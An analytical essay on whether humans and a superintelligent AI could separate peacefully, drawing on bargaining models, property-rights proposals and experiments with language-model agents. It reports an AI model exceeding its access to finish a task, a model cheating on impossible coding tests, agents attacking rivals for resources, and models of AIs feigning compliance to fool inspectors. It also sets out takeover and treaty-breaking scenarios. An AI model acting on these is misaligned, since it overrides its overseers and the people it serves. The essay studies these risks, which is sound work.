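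Political scientists have studied this situation among states. A preventive war is one that a declining power starts because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) argues that people and AI are unusually likely to end up in one. One of his examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor, before Iraq could build a nuclear weapon. He also describes bargains that fail because the disputed thing is itself a source of power. Two armies can't easily agree on who gets the high ground, since whoever holds it could use it to demand more. He thinks an off switch poses the same problem. A self-sufficient base on Mars would too, because it would give the AI most of what it needed to ignore the rest of the agreement.

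But Goldstein also cites work by the political scientist James Fearon, which suggests that rational rivals can often avoid war when power shifts gradually. This supports Potapov's scenario, in which the exit takes decades. It would be less reassuring if a sudden improvement in the AI's abilities shortened the exit from half a century to a few years.

A first strike might target other people. In *The Artilect War* (2008), Hugo de Garis predicts a conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who think it too dangerous. He mentions the hope that the machines will leave the planet "in search of bigger things", but thinks Terran politicians would have to prepare for the worst. He reasons that since the machines would be unbeatable once built, the Terrans would have to kill the Cosmists beforehand, and that the Cosmists would know this and arm themselves.

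De Garis expected billions of deaths, based on extending a graph of the deaths in major wars since Napoleon. This is a poor way to forecast a war, and it would also have produced a forecast of terrible losses for the decades after 1945. His point about timing is better, because people must decide before anyone knows whether the machines will leave peacefully, so the hope that they will can't reassure them.

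There are also reasons to expect people to do nothing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is about rival states, suggests that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that a state may be unable to destroy a rival's AI programme. It is also hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. A robot mine on Mars would look harmless, so other countries would be reluctant to interfere with one that belonged to a nuclear power. The AI could then leave mainly because people were complacent or afraid of one another.

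Potapov acknowledges that people may be unable to promise continued cooperation and that the AI may be unable to prove it won't attempt a takeover. But he thinks the exit option could itself reduce tension. If people knew that the AI had a good alternative to fighting, they would have less reason to strike first, and the AI would then have less reason to fear them. This is plausible for people who would be content to see the AI leave, but those who expected it to come back stronger would have more reason to strike first.

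### What Earth's factories are worth

People have bargaining power while the AI still needs deliveries from Earth. Potapov suggests giving the AI access to critical parts only if it accepts limits and inspection at each stage. He also hopes a calm period of cooperation would give people time to study the AI and use its abilities to improve their oversight of it.

Mohseni models how long this kind of bargaining power could last. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. An AI that cares nothing for people will give them at most a share 1 − θ of the available resources, since their help is worth no more than that to it. To be as well off as they were before AI, people need a share of 1/*s*, where *s* is how many times more productive AI has made the resources they hold.

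If *s* is 4, people need a quarter of the resources, and an exchange that leaves them no worse off is possible until the AI is 75% independent. If *s* is 10, the limit is 90%. At 100%, no such exchange is possible however large *s* is, because people contribute nothing and every unit they keep is a loss to the AI. People could end up worse off well before these limits, since an AI that bargains hard will give them only enough to keep the factories running.

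Even a part the AI badly needs gives people little bargaining power if the AI can get it from several suppliers. Mohseni shows that identical groups of suppliers will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. A colony on Mars that depended entirely on Earth's chips could still buy them cheaply if three rival countries made them. To get a better deal, the suppliers would have to act together, and then most of the benefits might go to them rather than to humanity in general.

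Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on people for what they need, as well as how capable the systems are. For a Mars colony, this would mean tracking its imports. If the colony stopped ordering bearings one year and processors the next, people would know that they were losing influence over it. They would also know that each delivery they still made was helping it become self-sufficient.

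### "What do humans get?"

Potapov himself asks why the AI wouldn't turn on people once it is independent and fighting has become less dangerous for it, and what people would have gained by helping it.

Potapov answers that independence removes many of the reasons for conflict as well as the obstacles to it. An AI that nobody can switch off doesn't need to disable the switch. If it has its own mines and power stations, it no longer depends on Earth's. It can ignore people because they no longer threaten it. This would be a full departure, but Potapov doesn't claim that it would make the AI kind. How the AI treated people afterwards would still depend on its values and on whether the two sides had found ways to benefit each other. Humans would get a period of cooperation and, if he is right, there would then be less reason for war.

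Saklakov's formulas support him on shutdown. Once *p* is zero, Δ is −*r* − *C*, so fighting can only make the AI worse off. But this is true because the only benefit of fighting in his model is safety from shutdown. His AI gets the same reward per step after a takeover as before it, and the model has no land, metal or sunlight for the AI to take.

These are easy to add. Suppose seizing Earth would raise the reward of an independent AI from 1 to 1 + *g* in every later step. With *γ* = 0.99,

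Δ = 99*g* − 1 − *C*

If *C* is 10, the AI attacks when Earth would increase its reward by more than about 11%. If it becomes so strong that it would lose nothing by fighting, an increase of just over 1% is enough. Leaving protects people only if Earth is worth very little to the AI by the time it could take the planet with little loss.

Potapov would say that by then the AI no longer needs Earth to grow. That isn't quite enough for it to leave Earth alone, because, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares showed, an indifferent agent takes any resources that yield more than taking them uses up, whether or not it needs them. Mohseni similarly accepts that people lose nothing if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything they have, but an AI with insatiable goals would also want their land and energy. It could get these by outbidding people, without starting a war.

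Critch and Tsimerman describe a future in which a group of AI systems, already ruling the world after a war, builds a fleet of robots and a self-contained economy. The surviving humans don't notice because they no longer have the power to investigate. Once the machines can manage without people, they harvest the living world, humans included, as material and fuel for new AI systems. The machines never leave Earth, so the scenario doesn't directly test Potapov's argument. But they have nothing to fear from people and need nothing from them, which are the conditions he expects to reduce conflict.

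Distance would help protect Earth, since an AI on Mars would have to send machines back to take anything. How much it would gain depends on how far it had already expanded. If it had factories throughout the Solar System, Earth might add less than 1% to what it had. If it had only just become self-sufficient on Mars, Earth would offer more than nine times the mass of Mars and a complete set of working factories, which the AI would know well after decades of ordering parts from them.

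## Dividing territory by agreement

In Potapov's scenario, the AI stays away from Earth only while it has nothing to gain by coming back. Other writers propose that people and AI agree on who owns what, so that each has a reason to respect the border even when it wants something across it.

### Tegmark's three zones

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a "libertarian utopia" in which Earth is divided into three kinds of zone. Machine zones contain enormous robot factories and computing facilities but no biological life. In mixed zones, computers, robots, humans and hybrids of all three live together. Human-only zones ban technologically enhanced people and all machines with general intelligence at or above human level. Life there resembles life today, but with little poverty and cures for most diseases.

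Competing superintelligent AIs own most of the machine zones. They have agreed on a system of government whose only rule is to protect private property, including property owned by humans. The human-only zones began when groups of people agreed to ban the sale of land there to non-humans. In the mixed zones, land is the only thing people own that the machines want to buy, so it is extremely expensive. Most landowners there have sold a small part of their land in return for a basic income, guaranteed to them and their descendants forever.

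Tegmark says the machines have little effect on the human-only zones because the two economies are largely separate, and the machines need nothing from the people there. But this is hard to reconcile with his mixed zones, where the machines pay enormous prices for land. They would presumably want the land in the human-only zones too, so its owners depend on the property rule and the ban on sales.

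Tegmark doubts that the arrangement would last. The superintelligences might merge, or the smartest might take over. He also asks why machines that can do all human work better and more cheaply should respect human property. The futurist Ray Kurzweil suggests they will respect people for having created them. Tegmark replies that human DNA created human intelligence, yet people still use birth control, which keeps that DNA from being passed on.

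Even AIs that obeyed the property rule could end up with most of the land. They could persuade people to sell it for a life of luxury, or to campaign to end the ban on sales. A committed opponent of technology might sell some land to save a sick child. If a zone lost 0.1% of its remaining land each year, half would be gone in about 700 years and more than 99% in 5,000.

Tegmark adds that people who are educated, entertained and busy may have few children, which could drive humanity extinct in a few millennia. That timescale is plausible. If each generation were two-thirds the size of the one before, eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 56 generations, or roughly 1,700 years, without anyone breaking the property rule.

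### Places that people don't use

A more modest agreement might give AI only the Earth's interior, or let it buy land where hardly anyone lives.

Underground machines would leave fields and cities alone, and the rock would shield the machines from radiation. But rock gets 25 to 30 °C hotter with each kilometre of depth, so three kilometres down it is typically near 100 °C, hotter than processors usually run. The machines would have to pump their heat up to the surface, where it would warm the planet as much as heat from any other source. An agreement would therefore have to limit heat as well as territory. A limit of 1.7 × 10¹⁴ W, for example, would let the machines use about nine times as much power as humanity does now and would eventually warm Earth by about a quarter of a degree.

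Deserts would be easier to use. Solar panels with 20% efficiency covering the whole Sahara would supply about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ W on average, some 25 times humanity's present use. But a machine industry that started at humanity's present power use and doubled it every year would outgrow that supply within five years. The Sahara also belongs to about ten countries, and a few million people live there. An AI with modest needs might settle for such places permanently, but one that kept growing would have to expand into space.

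### Property and contracts for AI

An AI would need the legal right to own property before it could buy land, such as a desert, in its own name. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that people should give AIs this right, along with the rights to make contracts and to sue for damages. Their main reason was human safety rather than AI welfare.

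Without regular trade, people and AI might face a prisoner's dilemma. People can switch an AI off or retrain it, and a capable AI can attack people. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but if both attack, both end up worse off than if neither had. Regular trade gives each side something to lose by attacking. Suppose trade is worth 3 points a year to an AI, while cheating would bring it 5 points in the first year and only 1 a year afterwards because nobody would deal with it again. Cheating puts the AI ahead after one year, level after two and behind from the third year on.

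Legal rights make the trade more reliable. If a company promised an AI a share of its profits and then kept the money, an AI without legal standing couldn't sue. It would have little reason to cooperate for a payment that might never come.

This works only while people can make the AI worse off by refusing to deal with it. If it could take what it wanted every year, cheating would bring it 5 points a year instead of 3, so even a patient AI would cheat. Thompson models this choice with an AI that wants zinc belonging to humans and can either buy it or steal it. People can respond to theft by taking the zinc back and fining the AI or limiting its electricity. A harsh enough penalty makes trade the better choice, but only if the AI believes that people will impose it. If imposing the penalty would hurt people more than losing the zinc, they may let the theft go, and the AI can predict this.

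*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that would give AIs property in their computing power and their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The contract would reduce an AI's fear of shutdown, which is its reason to fight in Saklakov's model, and would also protect AIs from one another.

Sekatskaya argues that threatening an AI with destruction can work only if the AI values its own survival and its designers permanently keep an advantage in information and physical power. She doesn't expect them to keep it. This is a good argument against relying on threats forever, but it is also a problem for her contract, because people who had lost that advantage would struggle to enforce it.

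### The most that people could get

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, has argued that a misaligned AI would probably negotiate with people instead of killing them, because war usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. But such an AI may still offer people very little.

Suppose the Earth's resources are worth 100 points to an AI that is certain to win a war, but that it would lose 12 points in wrecked factories and time by fighting. War would leave it with 88, so it would reject any deal that gives it less. People would lose everything in a war, so they would accept anything above zero. Any deal that leaves people with between 0 and 12 points is therefore better for both sides than fighting. Skilful bargaining could get people close to 12 points but no more, because the AI would lose only 12 by going to war.

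Whether that is enough depends on how much people need. At the population density of Bangladesh, everyone alive would fit on about 4% of the world's land. But farming alone uses about a third of all land, and people also need metals, fuel and space for their waste. Assume, generously, that 5 points would keep everyone alive, and that what the AI would lose by defeating people halves every five years as it gets stronger.

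| Years from now | Most that people can get | If the two sides split the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.4 |

After just over six years, no deal that the AI would accept could keep everyone alive. If the two sides always split the difference, that point comes after about 16 months.

These figures are for an AI that cares nothing for people. Even slight concern for them would make it willing to leave them more. People could also keep more if the Earth were worth less to the AI. If the whole planet were worth only 10 points to the AI and it would still lose 12 points by defeating people, people could keep all of it.

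People might try to deter an AI from war by threatening to destroy chip factories and power stations. This could work while the AI depended on them. But even the world's entire nuclear arsenal might do little damage to an AI with factories throughout the Solar System. People are also unlikely to bargain as a single party. An AI could offer one country good terms to stay out of a war with the others, which would make the others easier to defeat.

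### Why a good bargain may not hold

People are in a better bargaining position before the AI is certain to win a war. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of winning, the winner gets all 100 points, and the fighting itself takes 12 points from the AI and 20 from people. On average, war would leave the AI with 58 points and people with 10. A treaty that gave the AI 70 and people 30 would be better for both.

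But suppose that in ten years the AI will be certain to win at a cost of 3. It could then break the treaty and demand everything except those 3 points. People who foresee this are choosing between a war now, worth 10 on average, and a treaty that gives them 30 for a decade and at most 3 afterwards. If they care mainly about the long run, they may prefer war. The AI would gain by convincing them that it would keep the treaty, but it faces a commitment problem because it cannot yet bind its stronger future self.

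*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more generally that deals between humans tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, and that this balance may not exist with a sufficiently intelligent and autonomous AI.

The landowners in Tegmark's mixed zones have an especially risky contract. They hand over their land at once in return for an income that is supposed to last forever, and the AI would still have the land if it stopped paying.

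### Ways to make promises last

People could ask for as much as possible while they still have power, and concentrate on things that an AI would find hard to take back. Knowledge of how to make a new medicine, for example, is much harder to take back than land once thousands of hospitals have it. People could also receive tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space before rapid growth begins, but these rights are worthless if the machines that control the resources ignore them. Early transfers to the AI are also risky, because some of them, like a base on Mars, would help it break the agreement later.

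Thompson suggests another form of early payment, in which the AI pays people for goods they haven't made yet. It can't steal goods that don't exist, and people can threaten to produce only enough to live on. This gives even very weak people some bargaining power over their own work, but none over territory, because land, metal and sunlight exist whether or not people work.

Mutual dependence can also keep an agreement going. In one version of Thompson's model, several powerful AIs compete for human output, and each takes less than it could because people would otherwise move to a rival's territory. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. This is encouraging for people living under AI rule, but less so for a separation, because the AI would then have little use for what humans produce.

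To discourage an attack, people could create dependence artificially with a dead man's switch, a device that would destroy something the AI valued if it attacked them. But they would have to keep the device working for centuries, even though the AI would have strong reasons to disable it, and an accident could set it off.

Institutions might do more than any single threat to keep an agreement in force. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of why elites share power. An elite that fears revolution can promise to raise taxes on the rich, but the poor expect it to break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote is more convincing, because the majority can then set taxes itself and the elite can't easily take the vote away.

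This is hard to apply to AI. Goldstein and Salib point out that AI voters could reproduce so easily that they might break the system. If every copy had a vote, an AI could copy itself into a majority overnight, but if AIs had no votes, they would have less reason to trust the institutions. The theory also assumes that the weaker side can revolt. Goldstein and Salib accept that elites would lose their special incentive to share if the risk of revolution fell to zero, though they doubt it will. They suggest that cheap new weapons could make citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and that AIs serving a government might have goals of their own. Neither point is very reassuring if the AIs are the elite and can protect themselves from any weapon people could build.

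The AIs may still need protection from one another. An AI that seized human land would weaken the property rule that protected its own factories from stronger AIs. If the land were worth 5 points and the AI had 1,000 points of property, it would do better to leave the land alone if seizing it carried more than a 0.5% chance of losing that property.

An agreement to respect property is the most promising restraint on AIs that no longer need or fear people, but the AIs could apply it only among themselves and exclude humans. The European powers did something similar at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they set rules for claiming parts of the African coast with no African representatives present. The rules helped the powers avoid fighting one another but didn't protect Africans. Humans would be harder to exclude in a society like Tegmark's mixed zones, where uploads, cyborgs and weak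 AIs blur the line between people and machines. An AI stronger than all the others combined would not need the agreement.

Verification makes any agreement easier to enforce while both sides have some power. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make it cheaper to monitor compliance, detect fraud and make credible contracts. Inspectors who found a hidden weapons factory in time could stop deliveries or call on other AIs for help. Once one side was overwhelmingly stronger, the weaker side might learn from inspections that the agreement had failed but would be unable to do anything about it.

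Verifying what the AI wants before it becomes too strong would be more useful. If people could confirm that keeping its promises was one of its final goals, as Bostrom suggested, the agreement could survive any shift in the balance of power. But engineers who could give a superintelligence that goal, and check that it would last, would have solved much of the alignment problem.

### Earth for humans and space for AI

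The simplest division would give Earth to humans and everything else to AI. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming the Moon, the planets or any other body in space as national territory, so under existing law governments have no territory there to give to AI.

Goldstein and Salib imagine humans and AIs spread across many planets, some fairly isolated, under a few shared rules for peaceful relations, rather than a universe divided this way. They prefer clear, medium-sized property claims to common ownership of space or an equal share for everyone, and would accept claims by whoever arrives first. Since machines travel through space more easily than people, a first-arrival rule could give AIs most of space without anyone reserving it for them.

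Other writers worry that the first arrivals would keep everything, but Goldstein and Salib reply that trade tends to move resources to whoever values them most, regardless of who owned them first. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel had enormous early advantages, and neither dominates world markets today. But trade could also eventually transfer Earth to AIs, if they were willing to pay more for it than people were. A lasting human reserve would therefore need a ban on sales, like the one in Tegmark's human-only zones. The ban would restrict the free trade that Goldstein and Salib defend, and people would have to resist very generous offers to repeal it.

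If the border were at the top of the atmosphere, machines that never crossed it could still block Earth's sunlight, beam down too much power or divert an asteroid toward Earth. The agreement would therefore also have to guarantee daylight, limit heat and regulate anything moving near Earth. It would need to settle what happened to the AI's computers on Earth, whether people could travel through its territory, and whether they could build another superintelligence.

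Both sides would have reasons to sign such an agreement. The AI would get almost all the matter and sunlight in the Solar System, and people would keep the only planet they can live on without machinery. But people would have to make their largest concession first, by letting the AI leave while they could still stop it. The AI's largest concession, letting sunlight reach the Earth, would come much later, when it had enough solar collectors around the Sun to block that light and nobody could force it to keep the agreement.

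## What present AI systems do when left to themselves

Most scenarios of peaceful separation assume that the AI has little use for what lies in human territory, which would make an agreement over territory easier to keep. Many also assume that AIs would prefer their own company or projects to dealing with people. Since 2025, researchers have been testing what large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do when they have no task or are free to stop.

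### Two copies of Claude

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's tests, for Claude Opus 4. Its researchers had connected two copies of the model and given them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most were discussing cosmic unity, often using Sanskrit, strings of emoji and blank space to represent silence. Across 200 of these conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

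Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that the conversations tended to end up in, and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. The model also entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

The conversations resemble *Her*, where Samantha and her new friends move beyond words. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, however, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before reaching the emoji and the silence. A model with a strong preference for its own company would presumably have continued. The long, ecstatic conversations seem to have depended on a set-up that kept prompting the copies for another message.

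A feedback loop could produce them without any such preference. Jake Eaton described the state in roughly these terms when he interviewed Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) discusses a proposed explanation in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. If every message were 5% more effusive than the last, the sixtieth would be about 18 times as effusive as the first.

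Ko and Geiping also ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. A model debating itself drifted towards a style of its own, but two different models influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with seven models, each holding 60-message conversations with itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the blissful state within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. The state therefore occurs in other companies' models as well as Anthropic's, but it isn't typical of every model, and even the two Claude models differed.

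The researchers then gave the models ordinary requests with the whole conversation still in context. Conversations that had ended in bliss did not make the models refuse harmless requests more often, so if the bliss was a kind of withdrawal, it ended as soon as someone made a request.

### Choosing to end a conversation

*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) tested withdrawal more directly by having three openly available models continue real conversations between people and chatbots. The models could leave by using a tool, writing a special phrase or saying yes when asked whether they wanted to leave. They left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations.

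The true rates are probably lower. The models were continuing another model's side of the conversation, which may have raised the figures up to fourfold, and about 22% of the apparent decisions to leave in answer to the direct question were false alarms. After correcting for both, Ensign and colleagues estimated that models would leave 0.06–7% of real conversations. The estimates vary so much with the model and how the researchers offered the exit that it is hard to say how much any model "wants" to leave.

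They also wrote a set of prompts based on situations in which some models leave. Even on these, the median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for openly available ones. Models left over harmful requests and abuse, but also over role-play and disgusting subjects. One model left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake and it lost confidence in its answers. These are reasons to avoid a particular conversation, and none suggests that the model found people too slow or dull.

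Anthropic got a similar result when it let Claude Opus 4 end conversations with 850 simulated users. The model most often ended conversations about harmful content, privacy violations and sexual content, and least often ended those about coding, legal advice or explaining a concept. In another test, it chose between pairs of tasks, and some of the tasks amounted to doing nothing. It preferred doing nothing to 87% of harmful tasks, but to only 8% of beneficial ones. However, it preferred tasks that let it do as it liked to tasks with detailed instructions, which is slight evidence for scenarios in which an AI would rather follow its own pursuits.

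Companies trained all these models to be helpful and to avoid harm, so the models' choices are weak evidence of how an AI would behave if its training had gone wrong. Ending a chat is also a very small withdrawal, because the model gives up nothing and continues to answer other users.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, looked much more like a separate society. It is a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, programs that use a language model to act on their own over many steps. By 29 March it reported 2.36 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). Within days of the opening, agents had apparently founded a religion about crustaceans, written manifestos against humanity and begun inventing a private language.

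Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argues that people were behind most of the Moltbook activity that made the news. Many of the agents run on software called OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, and one told by a person to post should be less regular. Li tested the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in Moltbook's first two weeks. About 15% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 55% looked human-influenced and 30% were unclear. None of the six themes that had attracted attention came from a clearly autonomous account. Li also cites the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents.

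Posting rhythm is only a rough guide to whether an agent is acting on its own. An agent may post irregularly because its computer keeps crashing, and one that posts every four hours may be following a script that a person wrote. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. But Li reports in one place that the irregular accounts came back first, and in another that the regular ones did, which weakens the check. The drop in anti-human manifestos, from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, is more persuasive.

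Other researchers disagree about how much people were involved. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates that people steered only 15–20% of the active posters, based on posting patterns and what the profiles disclosed. It excludes the 58% of posts that were automated spam for creating digital tokens. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats the site as having no human users. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* takes the safest position, that nobody can tell from the site's data whether a given agent acts on its own, is directed by a person, or is a person posting.

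Even if the agents had written every post themselves, Moltbook would be poor evidence that they preferred one another's company. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. Almost 94% of comments were direct replies to a post and received no replies themselves. The agents also wrote a lot about people. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that "my human" was one of their characteristic phrases, though Li traced it to the site's instructions, which suggested sharing something the agent had helped its human with. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the agents still worked as people's assistants and programmers elsewhere.

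### Agents with no task

Agents without tasks from an owner would be closer to the AI in these scenarios. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told agents built on six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, with memory kept between cycles.

In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project, such as designing an algorithm based on ant trails. In four it ran experiments on itself, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, while Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy. No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its limits or tried to continue after the session ended.

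This is the best evidence here for an AI content with its own pursuits, but it is weak. The agents could only use their memory and send messages to the operator, so there was nothing for them to take. Even if each run had a 15% chance of producing a request for more capabilities, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 18 runs. The evidence about any single model is much weaker, because a model that made such a request in half its runs would still have a one-in-eight chance of making none in three runs.

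In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents more freedom for much longer, leaving them to live for themselves on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a computing budget, and running out counted as death. The agents wrote essays, composed over a thousand pieces of music and ran their own websites. They also developed a protocol under which an encrypted copy of an agent could move to another computer if the other agents agreed that its host had died. This has a little in common with Potapov's exit option, though the protocol was meant as a backup rather than a way to get away from people.

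The agents were nowhere near self-sufficient. None earned enough to stay running, so the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. The first money any of them earned independently was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of one agent's essays. People also had to create the agents' accounts and repair their failures. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment, but they point out that people controlled the budgets, watched the agents and could stop any of them.

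Much of the agents' independence also came from their instructions. At first they mostly reacted to messages. Their default prompt described a personal assistant that was not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power. The researchers removed this description and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Activity the agents started themselves then rose steeply, although other changes around the same time may have contributed.

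### Agents with something to gain

Agents are less placid when they have a goal and something blocks it. To finish its task in the security test that Yudkowsky described, OpenAI's o1 used access that nobody had meant to give it. Masumori and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which language-model agents short of resources sometimes put survival ahead of their assigned tasks, and even attacked competitors.

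Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 found a milder form of the same problem. On programming tasks that a hidden fault made impossible, the model cheated in 51% of attempts, for example by writing code that worked only for the test. When told to report the problem instead, it cheated in 19%. This cheating put the measured result ahead of what the user wanted, although it isn't the same as taking resources.

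These findings are compatible with the calm behaviour of idle agents. An agent with no goal has no reason to take anything, and an agent writing philosophy in ten short cycles already has all the memory it needs. An AI living apart from people would have projects lasting years, and more computers might help with any of them, so it would probably behave more like an agent with a task than an idle one. But the agents in these tests were mostly pursuing goals that people had set, and an AI that chose its own goals might choose less demanding ones.

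### What would count as evidence

None of the systems in these studies could leave. They ran on computers that people owned, and most could do little except produce text. Drifting towards talk of cosmic unity does not give a model a lasting goal of seeking it, and a new prompt can change the subject at once. Prompts can also change the views a model states. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that models expressed a more human-centred view of nature when told they were tax accountants.

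Better evidence would come from agents that had a long project of their own and could reach resources that people were using. Suppose researchers gave such an agent 10 units of computing, then 100, then 1,000. If it used 10, 12 and 12, its demand would have a limit, at least on that scale, as expected of an agent with a satiable goal. If it used 10, 100 and 1,000, it would be hard for people to live alongside. If the agent left other people's computers alone even when using them would have sped up its work, and kept doing so under different prompts, after further training and as its abilities grew, that would be strong evidence of contentment. Taking those computers for a small gain would be evidence against it.

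A preference for other AIs' company would also have to hold when agents had something to lose by choosing it. Agents might show this by repeatedly giving up computing time to talk to one another, or by returning to the same partners without a timer or an owner prompting them. Moltbook's agents rarely even returned one another's comments.

Restraint in a test would still be hard to interpret, because an agent that knew it was being tested might hide how much it wanted, as the AIs in Mohseni's model hide their abilities. Greedy behaviour would be more informative, since an agent has an obvious motive to understate its needs and hardly any to exaggerate them.

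## Whether a separation would last

If an AI agent left other people's computers alone in a test, that would show restraint by one AI for a short time. A peaceful separation has to last for centuries or longer, including among AIs that nobody has built yet. If it had a 0.01% chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to stay below about one in 1.4 million.

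Assuming a constant risk is a simplification, because some protections might get stronger with time. But four things could end a separation even if the first AI to leave never changed its mind: people could build another AI, one of several AIs could start to expand, the machines that took the most resources could outnumber the rest, or some machines could return to take Earth.

### Building another one

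People could undo a separation by replacing the AI that left. Yudkowsky gives the hypothetical example of an AI that retires to the woods with a solar panel, which the company would then replace. If that company gave up, he adds in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, others would continue. He compares this to how some people stop working once they have a million dollars, while others, such as Elon Musk, keep going.

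What happens to Earth therefore depends on the least contented AI that anybody builds. If each new superintelligence had an independent 90% chance of leaving Earth alone, the chance that ten in a row would do so is 35%, and the chance for thirty is 4%. This may be too pessimistic, since AIs trained in the same way might all turn out alike. It may also be too optimistic, because a company that had just lost an expensive AI would change the training to stop the next one from leaving. If that worked, the next AI would stay and serve people. If it only partly worked, the company might get an AI that still didn't share its makers' goals but no longer wanted to leave.

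Punishing AIs for trying to leave could also teach them to hide it. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology model what happens when people run fewer copies of an AI as a penalty for pursuing its own ends. In one example, serving people properly slows an AI's growth by 10%, pretending to do so slows it by 15%, escaping human control slows it by 20%, and inspectors are wrong 10% of the time. Honest AIs grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56% of growth. If the penalty is smaller, AIs do better by ignoring the rules, and if it is larger, they do better by pretending, because inspectors sometimes punish honest AIs by mistake but never catch the pretenders.

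Yudkowsky proposes to address replacement with an international treaty that shuts down the development of superintelligence everywhere. Such a treaty would have to last as long as the separation, but a departure might make it easier to agree on, since governments would have seen an AI escape and companies would have less hope of profiting from the next one.

The departed AI might also enforce a ban itself. If its industry doubled every year, a five-year lead would make that industry 32 times as large as a newcomer's that started at the same size and grew at the same rate. Enforcement by the AI would deal with replacement, but it would bring the arrangement closer to AI rule.

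### One AI that wants more

Suppose a hundred equally powerful AIs have moved into space and 99 of them are content with what they have. The last one doubles its industry every year. Within seven years, its industry is larger than that of the other 99 combined. Their restraint doesn't protect Earth unless they also stop the expanding AI, and they have to do that before it outgrows them.

AIs that left might not defend Earth. An AI that left because it had no interest in Earth would have no obvious reason to defend it, and AIs that did care would each prefer that another did the work. Lo and Zhao find a similar problem among people. In their model, some people make the effort to check which AIs are helpful and support only those, while others enjoy the benefits without checking. If everybody benefits equally, the people who check have fewer descendants and eventually disappear. If they keep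 enough of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people are already doing it.

The 99 would have a better reason to act if they expected the expanding AI to take their territory next. Their alliance would then protect Earth only if they agreed to act when the AI tried to take Earth, rather than when it tried to take the asteroids they used.

### Lineages that spread

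Rivalry requires at least one ambitious AI at the start, but selection can produce one later. If AIs copy themselves with variations and some variants spread faster, those variants will eventually hold most of the resources, even if no individual AI becomes greedier.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled colonists who travel between "oases", such as stars, separated by nearly empty space. A small "seed" lands, builds an industry and launches more seeds. Colonists vary in what they want, no authority can enforce property rights in empty sites, and whoever arrives first keeps the site. After enough generations, the colonists at the front are nearly all descendants of those who moved fastest. A lineage that spread 1% more slowly would be 100 light-years behind by the time the front had travelled 10,000 light-years, and would find the best sites taken.

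This leaves colonists at the frontier with nothing to spare for luxuries. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes them as living much like wild plants. They launch many seeds, of which on average only one survives to found a new colony. They use up each site as fast as they can, with no concern for what happens to it after they leave.

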